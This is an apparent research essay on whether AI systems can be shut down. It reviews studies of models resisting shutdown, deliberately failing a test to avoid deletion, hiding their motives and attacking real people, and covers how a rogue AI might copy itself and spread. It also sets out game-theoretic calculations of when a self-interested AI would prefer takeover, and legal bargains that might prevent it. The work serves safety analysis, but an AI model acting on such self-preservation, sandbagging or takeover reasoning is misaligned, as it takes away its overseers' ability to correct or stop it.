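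Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most compliant models in one study and the least compliant in the other. The most likely reason is that Biyani and colleagues gave the models orders, whereas Zhang and colleagues had a simulated person describe a problem, leave the decision to the model and then stay silent. Many models seem willing to stop when told to, but bad at choosing to stop on their own when the person needs them to.

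Newer models are not always more compliant. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61 per cent of episodes, more often than the older Haiku 4.5. In 43 per cent of those episodes, it handed the decision back to the person, which Zhang and colleagues counted as delay, though many operators would welcome it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had some of the lowest rates, and when they resisted, they argued or stalled without hiding anything.

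### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for this behaviour: the model is trying to finish its task, it has misunderstood what people want, it is imitating the people and fictional machines it has read about, or it puts some value on its own survival. They predict different things when an experimenter changes one part of the situation at a time:

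| Explanation | If people cancel the task | If people make the order clear | If the model faces deletion rather than restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finishing the task** | Resistance ends | It ends if the order outranks the task | Little change if the work stops either way |
| **Misunderstanding** | It may end, if cancelling makes the order clearer | It ends | Little change |
| **Imitation** | It depends on the character | It depends on the character | It probably rises, as it would in a story |
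| **Valuing survival** | It continues | It continues | It rises |

Mao's definition of indifference suggests testing how a model responds when its task is cancelled. In one version of their request to stop, Biyani and colleagues told the model that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its work. This version produced the least resistance in all three kinds of work. In recorded conversations with programmers, the resistance rate was 0.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop.

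The reasons that models gave also suggest that they kept going because of the task or because of doubts about the order. Some put the task first, while others cited nearly finished work they could submit or called the request suspicious. In the programmers' conversations, almost a fifth of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. But some models carried on after the signature check had confirmed the order, so doubts about its source can't explain every case.

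Zhang and colleagues came closest to separating survival from the other motives. When the model faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, it blocked the outcome in 12 per cent of episodes, down from 24 per cent. It cited its own fate in 3 per cent of episodes, down from 10 per cent, but still cited the task in 12 per cent. When the work had a reliable fallback, the model cited the task about half as often and its own fate just as often. So there seem to be at least two kinds of resistance, with different remedies.

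The researchers also built pairs of scenarios that asked for the same decision but changed who stood to lose. In one pair, a model took a short knowledge test. It gave wrong answers on purpose in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to its deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score changed nothing. The model had no unfinished work to protect, so this is some of the best evidence that a model's own fate can affect what it does.

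Other pairs suggested the opposite. Models asked to delete their own memory resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. When a budget cut threatened an ordinary piece of software, they protected it at least as often as they protected themselves. A human-like machine might do the same, since people also risk more for patients than for themselves. But an operator who saw only the overall rate of resistance would mistake this concern for others for a fear of death.

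Models don't reliably tell people which motive they are acting on. Zhang and colleagues could read the private reasoning of three models. In 35 of gpt-oss-120b's 79 episodes of self-preservation, the reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of those 35. Qwen3.8-27B kept returning to its assigned goal and often planned to hide its actions, and Zhang and colleagues thought this looked more like playing a part.

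### Teaching a model to argue for its life

Imitation is the hardest of the four explanations to test, because a model that imitated a frightened person well enough would behave as that person does. One approach is to change what a model imitates and see how its behavior changes. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on sample answers in which an AI treats its continued operation as worthwhile. Some answers gave the AI a personal stake in continuing, while others gave only practical arguments, such as the loss of unfinished work.

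They then tested the model in 36 new conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The version that had learned the most explicit first-person reasons defended itself most strongly. In one conversation, it played the assistant at a university help desk during a change of systems. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running.

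A model can learn a general habit of arguing for its survival from text alone, and it will apply the habit in situations the text never described. Developers might teach it this habit by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who examined a sample of the datasets were right only 63 per cent of the time when they predicted a behaviour each would cause, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

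None of this proves that larger models acquired their resistance in the same way, or that imitation is harmless, since a convincing imitation would guard the off switch too. For an operator's purposes, a value differs from a performance in how stable it is. A person who is afraid of dying stays afraid after changing jobs. Researchers could test a model's stability by varying its role and the style of the story while keeping the real consequences fixed, and measuring how much of its other goals it would give up to stay on. If that amount stayed roughly the same, the model would have something like the survival term in the off-switch example. Current models' rates of resistance change so much with the wording and setting that most of them don't seem to place a stable value on staying on.

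### From maths problems to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future models probably will too unless people act to prevent it. But he argues that this is weak evidence of whether a model would resist when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. He gives four reasons, all based on the maths experiment. First, the experiment involved no threat of serious harm. Second, it was a single study of a single task. Third, once the instructions were clear, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, which was already known for safety problems. Fourth, making the instructions even clearer eliminated the resistance.

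The newer studies weaken the second and third reasons, since researchers have now found resistance in many tasks and in models from many companies. For example, all 15 models that Zhang and colleagues tested showed some self-preservation when the decision was about giving up access or computing power. The fourth reason holds up better, since the best models nearly always obey a clear and verifiable order. The first still stands because none of these experiments shows what a model would do if it believed that carrying on would kill people. A model that resists shutdown to protect a clinic's notes might well stop if it believed the clinic's patients would otherwise die.

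Extrapolating from the low rates would be equally rash. Uuk and colleagues point out that weak evidence about today's systems can't be used to set limits on what more capable ones may do. Migliarini and colleagues warn developers not to train models to score well on their test, because this could hide the behaviour without removing its cause. Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test, though. Zhang and colleagues read the private reasoning of three models, and two of them called almost every episode a test but still showed self-preservation in 29 and 48 per cent of episodes.

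Even a low rate of self-preservation could be too high for a superintelligence. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in Zhang and colleagues' study, at 4 per cent of episodes. If that rate held in real use, operators who needed the model to step aside once a week would meet resistance about twice a year. They could try again with today's models, but a superintelligence might need to resist successfully only once to prevent further attempts.

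## Noticing the danger, deciding to act and reaching every copy

Even a machine that never resisted shutdown would keep running until somebody switched it off. The optimist also assumes that people will notice the danger, decide to act and reach the whole system. Any of these three premises can fail even if the switch works.

### Noticing

People judge a system mostly by how it behaves when they are looking, but a system that can tell when it is being watched may behave differently at other times. Tests of AI now have this problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a system behaves as its developers intend.

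Considering a possibility is not the same as acting on it, but it makes good results harder to trust.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

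A human-like machine could behave better under observation without plotting anything. Nurses, for example, may wash their hands more carefully when a supervisor is on the ward, out of habit, embarrassment or a wish to make a good impression.

People may also see the harm without knowing what caused it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker proved key to shaping the international response. Officials who wrongly blamed a rival government might spend the most valuable days preparing for conflict with it.

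### Deciding

Many proposals for safe shutdown rely on a machine that lets people turn it off. Conitzer points out that people must then judge correctly whether to turn it off, and act on that judgment. He doubts that we can assume they will do either. They may have trouble assessing the system, although having AI systems debate each other might help. They may also be tempted to keep the system running because they enjoy its benefits.

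Even an owner who understands the danger can be strongly tempted to leave a system on. Suppose that stopping the system would cost its owner $10 billion, and that leaving it on would do $1 trillion of harm if it is dangerous. On those figures alone, stopping it is worthwhile once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent. But if only $20 billion of the harm would fall on the owner, an owner who considers only its own losses will wait until the chance exceeds 50 per cent.

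Dependence on the system also makes stopping it more expensive for everyone else. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on it so heavily that stopping it would cost society $300 billion, even a regulator who cared only about the public would wait until the chance of danger reached 30 per cent. Conitzer suggests that people might return to an earlier, slightly less capable system if the damage from the shutdown was not too immediate. That would work only if somebody had kept the earlier system ready. Having this fallback might also make the machine easier to stop, since current models cite their unfinished work less often when the work has a reliable fallback.

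Competition adds to the pressure. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company or country does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. They argue that nobody in this position can hold back alone, so the law has to coordinate them. They note that the European Union's AI Act already requires some systems to have a means of safe deactivation, but question how well such measures would work.

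Their subject is the race to build AI, but a company deciding whether to switch off a finished system would face similar incentives if its rivals kept theirs running. It would face this dilemma only while it doubted that its own machine would destroy it. If it were certain, it would gain nothing by keeping the machine running, whatever its rivals did. In practice the evidence would probably be ambiguous, so each company could easily hope that the dangerous machine was someone else's.

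### The return of GPT-4o

Attachment is harder to plan for than dependence, because a replacement that does the same job may not satisfy users who are attached to the original. The best-documented example concerns GPT-4o, which had been the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from most users' menus. The company allowed no transition period (Willison, 2025).

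Users protested within hours. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another user, who wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Within days, Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for paying customers and promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew it again.

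Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the protest's hashtag from nine days in August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent described practical dependence on it, such as a working routine built around it. About 6 per cent did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write public posts for effect, so these figures describe the protesters better than they describe ChatGPT's users in general.

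Many protesters also objected to having had no say. Lai links this complaint to posts that framed the protest as a matter of rights, though the data can't show that one caused the other. This complaint would be hard to avoid in an emergency, when there might be no time to consult anyone.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) tried again, giving about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that newer models had some of the warmth that people missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate how many people would have liked to use the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Protests began again. During a live podcast, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, and Fortune (2026) reports Altman's comment that relationships with chatbots were "no longer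 an abstract concept". This time OpenAI went ahead, retiring the model on 13 February.

The objections therefore delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. This is only weak evidence of how people would respond in a real emergency, because nobody was arguing that GPT-4o was about to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's concerns were milder. Wu records that the company had withdrawn an update that made the model too flattering, and that it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Many of the protesters might have accepted a shutdown if they had been warned that people would die.

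On the other hand, the protest would have happened whether or not GPT-4o wanted anything. A human-like superintelligence might strongly want to keep running, and might sincerely return its users' affection. It could tell millions of them so at once. Few of them would be guards it could persuade to release it, but they would include voters, customers and the operators' own staff. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that when a system inspires attachment, companies will keep it running for longer than is technically best.

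Even the second withdrawal was only partial, though most people could no longer choose GPT-4o from a menu. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that software developers could still reach the model through the company's programming interface. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from that interface a few days later, but a version dated November 2024 was still available in the summer.

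### One switch becomes many

OpenAI could have completely shut down its own GPT-4o service. But if a machine copies itself to other people's computers, no single owner can shut down every copy, and stopping it depends on people removing copies faster than it makes them.

Suppose each copy makes one more every day. People must then remove more than half of all the copies each day to reduce their number. Starting from 1,000 copies, removing 60 per cent a day would take about a month to bring the number below one, while removing 90 per cent a day would take five days. A week's delay in raising the alarm would multiply the starting number by 128. Real copying would be less regular, but the example shows why slow decisions would make the copies much harder to remove.

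Ownership is as much of an obstacle as speed. A company can switch off its own machines, and a court can give orders within its own country, but neither can easily shut down a data centre abroad. If 20 owners hold copies and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of acting in time, the chance that all of them do is about 36 per cent. A single owner who refuses, or doesn't believe the warning, could leave a copy that replaces the rest.

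Physical requirements limit this kind of spread. The most capable AI systems need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which only some buildings can supply. If a superintelligence needed such buildings too, people would know roughly where to look. But storing a mind takes much less equipment than running it. A stored copy draws little attention and can be run later, so people might shut down every running copy without terminating the superintelligence.

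### Stopping a machine everywhere at once

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He assumed that it threatened people on a catastrophic scale and could survive without human maintenance. He looked at three measures that one country might be able to take alone, at short notice and with global reach: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and other AI programs that would fight the rogue one.

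A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless, metal-clad building would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may have comparable protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

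The pulses could wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to fight back, while the machine might carry on with shielded robots or restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this method would ever hold.

Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop the system from spreading further and coordinating its copies. The largest network providers could try to do this by withdrawing the routes that connect them to one another. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably based outside the US.

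Another approach would target the 13 root servers at the top of the internet's address book, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Vermeer considers this more practical, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the servers are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But other computers keep their own copies of the address book, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day. A capable machine might not need the names, which exist mainly for people's convenience.

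Cutting the physical connections would be harder still. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. None of these methods would destroy any copies of the machine. People would still have to find and destroy them without the internet, while the outage disrupted finance, public safety and industrial control systems.

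The remaining option is to use other software against the rogue system. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply quickly and use up the computing power the system needed, and "hunter/killer" AI, which would find and delete its copies. A hunter/killer AI would have to be as capable as the rogue system while staying under human control, and Vermeer warns that these requirements may conflict. However, its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. If the hunter/killer AI also had human-like motives, it might side with the rogue system, as some current models have sided with another model when their task could lead to its shutdown.

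Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that countries should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. The study deliberately deals with a very late stage and leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better wherever people can identify specific targets. His findings therefore don't show that people couldn't stop a machine that was still in one building, but they do make it very important to act before it spreads.

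### What a copy loses when it is deleted

Vermeer's study also leaves out attempts to deter or persuade the machine. Whether those could work on a human-like mind would depend partly on what it thought it lost when people deleted one of its copies.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman, considers this kind of mind. Brain emulations would be cheap to copy, and the copies would gradually diverge as they had different experiences. Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of related copies that were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He called these groups superorganisms. For example, an employer could train one emulation, make a thousand copies for a day's work and delete them in the evening, but only if the copies didn't fight for their lives.

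In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson imagines such arrangements as an ordinary part of working life. An emulation with a small job makes a short-lived copy, or "spur", which works for a few hours and then either ends or retires to run much more slowly and cheaply. Hanson suggests that emulations might see the end of a spur as something like forgetting an afternoon, rather than as a death.

A human-like machine could take any of these views, and each would give its operators a different problem:

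| How a copy sees its own deletion | What it would want to prevent | What more copies would do for it |
|---|---|---|
| **Death** | Its own deletion, even if a thousand others survive | Nothing for its own survival, though it might want successors |
| **Lost memory** | The loss of recent experience, and above all the deletion of the last copy | Make it much safer |
| **Acceptable sacrifice** | Harm to the group or its cause | Strengthen the group |

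If a machine saw deletion as death, each copy would be hard to switch off. But the machine would have less reason to spread, since a copy on another computer wouldn't save the one being deleted. If it saw deletion as memory loss instead, it would give up individual copies easily but have a strong reason to make more of them.

The off-switch example shows how this calmness could mislead people. The machine there let people decide as long as the value it put on its survival, s, was below 20. Suppose s is 1,000, but the machine cares only whether at least one copy survives. If ten other copies each have an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance that all ten are lost is 1 in 1,024. Deleting this copy then puts slightly less than one unit at stake, which is below 20, so the machine lets people decide. If there are no other copies, the full 1,000 is at stake, so it doesn't let them. Operators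 who had switched off many copies without trouble might discover this only when they reached the last one.

A copy's view could also change as it ran. A spur that has existed for three hours has little to lose, but a copy left running overnight at the speed of Vinge's imaginary prisoner would have lived for more than a thousand years. It would be hard to persuade that copy that termination only meant forgetting an afternoon. Operators could keep each copy's life short, but they would lose whatever it had learned.

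Shulman and Hanson both assume a world where competition has had time to select for minds that accept deletion. An emulation of a single volunteer would not have gone through that selection, and might cling to life as firmly as the volunteer did. Its makers could look for a volunteer who was unusually relaxed about being deleted, but that person's copies might readily die for one another. Shulman thought such a group's unity could help solve global coordination problems, but could also make the group more likely to override human values. People trying to stop a thousand frightened copies might persuade some to surrender in return for their lives, but that offer would mean little to copies willing to die for the rest.

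## Termination as a threat and bargains as the alternative

Offering to spare a machine is the reverse of threatening to terminate it, and both work only by influencing what the machine chooses to do. To deter a machine, people must make it expect to lose more than it would gain by misbehaving. It has to value what it would lose, believe that people can and will carry out the threat, and expect them to spare it if it behaves. The economist Thomas Schelling stressed the importance of this last condition. "One more step and I shoot" deters a burglar only if he believes he won't be shot if he stops.

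A human-like machine would want to live for its own sake, so termination would take away something it valued. It would believe the threat only if it thought people could catch it and reach every copy. It would also have little reason to expect mercy, because companies routinely retire AI systems that have done nothing wrong. A superintelligence that had read about GPT-4o's retirement might conclude that good behaviour would only postpone its own end.

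### When takeover is the better bet

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) works out when a self-interested machine would do better to seize control than to obey. The machine earns a reward r for each time step it runs. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 99 per cent of the same reward now. While the machine obeys, people shut it down permanently with probability p at each step.

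An obedient machine is still running after t steps with probability (1 − p)^t, so obedience is worth

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

A machine that takes over loses a one-off amount C, earns nothing during the first step, and then earns r at every later step with no risk of shutdown. Takeover is therefore worth γr/(1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, obedience is worth 50.25r and takeover is worth 99r − C. The machine would therefore prefer takeover if C, the reward it gives up to take over, is less than 48.75r, or almost 49 steps' worth. Less patient machines would give up less. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk per step, the limit is about 3.7r. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk per step, the machine would not take over even if C were zero. Human-like impatience could therefore make a machine safer, although people would want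 a patient machine for long projects.

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. The following extension, which is not in his paper, drops that assumption. Let q be the chance of success, and suppose that a machine that fails gets nothing. Takeover is then worth 99qr − C. Even if it costs nothing, it pays only when q is above 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent. The answer depends heavily on how likely people are to shut down an obedient machine:

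| Risk of shutdown per step while obeying | Value of obeying | Chance of success needed for a free takeover to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0r | above 92% |
| 1% | 50.3r | above 51% |
| 10% | 9.2r | above 9% |

A machine that expects people to switch it off soon whatever it does has little to lose, so it will attempt a takeover even at poor odds. If people never shut down an obedient machine, obeying is worth 100r. Even a takeover that was certain to succeed and had no other drawback would be worth only 99r, because it uses up a step. So the risk of shutdown is the only reason to rebel in this model, and because that risk doesn't depend on how the machine behaves, it gives the machine no reason to behave well. To deter a takeover, operators would have to make termination almost certain for a machine that rebelled and very rare for one that obeyed. That is hard to do if they switch a machine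 off whenever they are suspicious, because false alarms shorten the life that an obedient machine can expect.

A human-like machine might need less encouragement than these figures suggest, because it might enjoy life more once it was free. If freedom doubled the value of each step, the 51 per cent in the table would fall to about 25 per cent.

People's fear of a machine can also make it more willing to fight. Saklakov argues that if the machine would lose nothing by fighting, no peaceful arrangement is stable, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. He keeps the risk of shutdown fixed, but notes that a machine expecting an attack would in effect face a higher one. If nervous operators raised the risk from 1 to 10 per cent per step, the lowest chance of success at which the machine would fight would fall from 51 to 9 per cent.

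### Certainty and severity

Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who has reviewed much of the research on deterrence, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Many offenders don't expect to be caught, so the threat of punishment does little to stop them. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council found that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raised the murder rate, lowered it or had no effect.

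Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that aggressors in war are also deterred only if they think they might get caught. A country that launched a nuclear attack could not expect to hide it from satellites and forensic laboratories, but the source of a sophisticated cyberattack can be much harder to trace. A superintelligence would presumably be better than any human criminal or government at avoiding detection. Deterrence would then depend on the certainty of catching it, which is where people would be weakest, and making the punishment harsher would do little to compensate.

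Adding a fear of death to Saklakov's model gives a similar result. Suppose the machine counts deletion as a loss of D, on top of the rewards it would miss. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the chance of success it needs for a free takeover stays between 50 and 51 per cent, however large D is. An obedient machine is also deleted in this model, only later, so a stronger fear of death lowers the value of obedience almost as much as it lowers the value of a takeover attempt with even odds. Fear would favour obedience much more if obeying offered a good chance of survival.

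### Why each side would strike first

Saklakov mostly looks at the problem from the machine's side, while *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers the choices of both people and AI systems. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is one of the philosophers who proposed machines that want to shut down. The paper considers AIs that have their own goals and are strong enough that they might escape human control, but too weak to be sure of it. Each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An attack by the AI permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

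| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people ignore the AI, it gets a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is therefore its best move whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one companies face in the race to build AI.

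Only the order of the numbers matters, and Salib and Goldstein trace that order partly to the law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, and the police and courts would back the company if the AI resisted. The company would get most of the benefit from the shutdown, while everyone would share the risk of retaliation. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, including some in which peace is easier to reach.

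Threatening the AI with further penalties, such as fines or prison, would add little deterrence in this game because the AI already expects people to delete it if they can. Similarly, someone already facing execution for one murder has little more to fear from committing a second.

A human-like machine could be an exception, because endless pain or isolation might be worse for it than deletion. If failure brought a penalty as bad as a successful takeover was good, the 51 per cent in the extended version of Saklakov's model would rise to about 75. But people would have to be willing to torture a machine that could suffer, perhaps after convicting it by mistake. The threat would also give the machine a new reason to escape, and might lead some people to side with it.

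### A promise not to switch it off

If the AI attacks because it expects to be shut down, people could try giving it a legal right not to be. Salib and Goldstein consider a version in which owners can still make the AI work for them but can't delete it. Without this right, an AI that doesn't resist gets nothing and people get 5,000. If the right moves 1,500 of that to the AI, it gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting people who exploit it. People get 3,500 by exploiting it, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Neither side would gain by changing course, so there is peace.

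This peace is fragile. Suppose a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so no division of 3,999 can satisfy both. The original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but this kind of right no longer solves it.

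The AI would also have good reason to doubt that the right would last. Any protection would burden people, so they would be tempted to withdraw it when the burden grew, and an AI that expected this would face the original game again. The temptation would be stronger if the AI was growing more powerful, because people might prefer to strike while they could still win. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the fear of a rising Athens that Thucydides blamed for the Peloponnesian War. If a machine improved itself as quickly as Bess's android, people would have a new reason to strike early every few hours.

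### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harmed them, as companies can. They intend these rights to give both sides something to gain from peace.

They illustrate this with an ordinary sale. If a buyer and a seller trade honestly, each gets 3, and if neither goes through with the deal, each gets 1. If only one cheats, by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. With no court to enforce the deal, each does better by cheating, so they don't trade. A court that makes cheats pay compensation can cut the reward for cheating to 2, which makes honest trade the better choice.

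No court could enforce a contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the losing side might not survive to sue. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Both sides can keep making such deals as long as they honor them, whereas an attack would end trade permanently. If each deal gives each side 3 units and a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000, each side gains slightly more from 1,667 deals (5,001 units) than from an attack.

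This sum leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more deals, but this is true only if the AI is extremely patient. With Saklakov's discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of deals worth 3 each is worth only 300 today. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the discount factor must be above 0.9994 or each deal must be worth more than 50. Trade could still prevent conflict, but only if the gains were large or the AI cared greatly about the distant future.

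Even then, trade would not make attacking irrational for a side that expected to be attacked, because it would still get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding back. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by signalling that people intend to cooperate. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace, and evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. The people in both cases had human motives, as the machine here would, but neither side was vastly more intelligent than the other.

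In return for this peace, people would give up some of their precautions. An AI that could sign contracts and hold money would no longer be confined, and its owner could no longer delete it at will. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on improving itself without human oversight and a requirement to let regulators see how it used its computing power. Salib and Goldstein (2024) argue in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that punishment can deter an AI once it has wealth and contracts to lose. Fines could also be reduced for minor offences, which isn't possible with deletion.

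### Resentment, fairness and the wish to fit in

Salib and Goldstein's players care only about their own payoffs, but people also care about how others treat them. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A purely self-interested player would accept any amount, but people reject offers of a fifth or less about half the time.

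Giving the AI a right not to be shut down creates a similar deal, worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to the people exploiting it. If the AI attacked instead, it would lose 500 and they would lose 2,500. A resentful AI would attack if it valued each unit of harm to people at more than a fifth of a unit of its own payoff. People could offer it more, but they would soon do better by leaving it alone.

Threats can also reduce goodwill. In an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, one player entrusted money to another, who could decide how much to give back. Some of the first players could threaten to fine the second player for returning less than they asked for. The second players returned the least when they faced this threat, and the most when the first player could have made it but chose not to. A human-like machine might likewise respond better to operators who could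 threaten it with deletion but didn't, provided it noticed their restraint and didn't take it for weakness.

In the original game, a machine sympathetic enough to value people's gains more than two-thirds as much as its own would do better by leaving peaceful humans alone than by attacking them. Gratitude might make it keep a bargain even after a better offer came along. Current models protect other models more when those models have cooperated with them, though this may only be imitation.

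The forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom* presents legal freedom as a way to reduce deception by AIs that have their own goals but can't yet take over the world. If people shut down or alter any AI that reveals such goals, the others have a reason to hide theirs. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would risk deactivation by stealing them, but it could buy them if it were allowed to own property.

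A commenter on the post replies that an AI will look for ways around whatever laws people set. If it could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease, it might accept a 40 per cent chance of being caught. The commenter thinks that people rarely plot like this because nearly all of them badly want to fit in with their culture, and doesn't expect powerful AIs to want this.

A human-like machine might share the human desire to fit in, which makes the case for bargaining stronger than it would be for a paperclip maker. But the machine might want to fit in with its own copies more than with people. It might also dislike the terms of the bargain. Salib and Goldstein think that rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement would make AIs more dangerous, and they make no firm recommendation about whether AIs should be able to vote. Most people would resent a law that let them work and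 own property but denied them privacy and children.

### When the machine no longer needs a deal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept that people could strike a useful deal with an AI that wanted to preserve itself but was too weak to overpower them. They expect it to last only until the AI could take over. Until then, the AI would have reason to pretend to share human goals. They argue that agreements between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. They compare advanced AI to an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same niche and may drive them out without meaning any harm.

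An example from Salib and Goldstein shows how much the balance of power matters. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so any deal that gave both sides more than that would be better for both than war. But if the machine had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent from a war and people could expect 4 per cent. A deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with at most 24 per cent. If the machine could win for certain without destroying anything, it would have no material reason to offer them anything.

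Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat people at little cost and no longer needed them. If the first AIs considered for rights were that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." But they think an AI could be better than people at every task and still gain from trading with them. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300 to do them. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

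The argument depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they need energy, so an AI that was short of energy might prefer to take theirs. A human-like machine might also want people's company or admiration, which no robot could easily replace. But it could get these without leaving people free, just as kings have enjoyed the company of courtiers who could not safely leave.

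Precautions could make a bargain more stable by making war worse for the AI. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an unreliable off switch makes attacking riskier for an AI. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over, which might hurt the AI much more than people. This system would help only if the AI couldn't disable it first, and the off switch has the same limitation.

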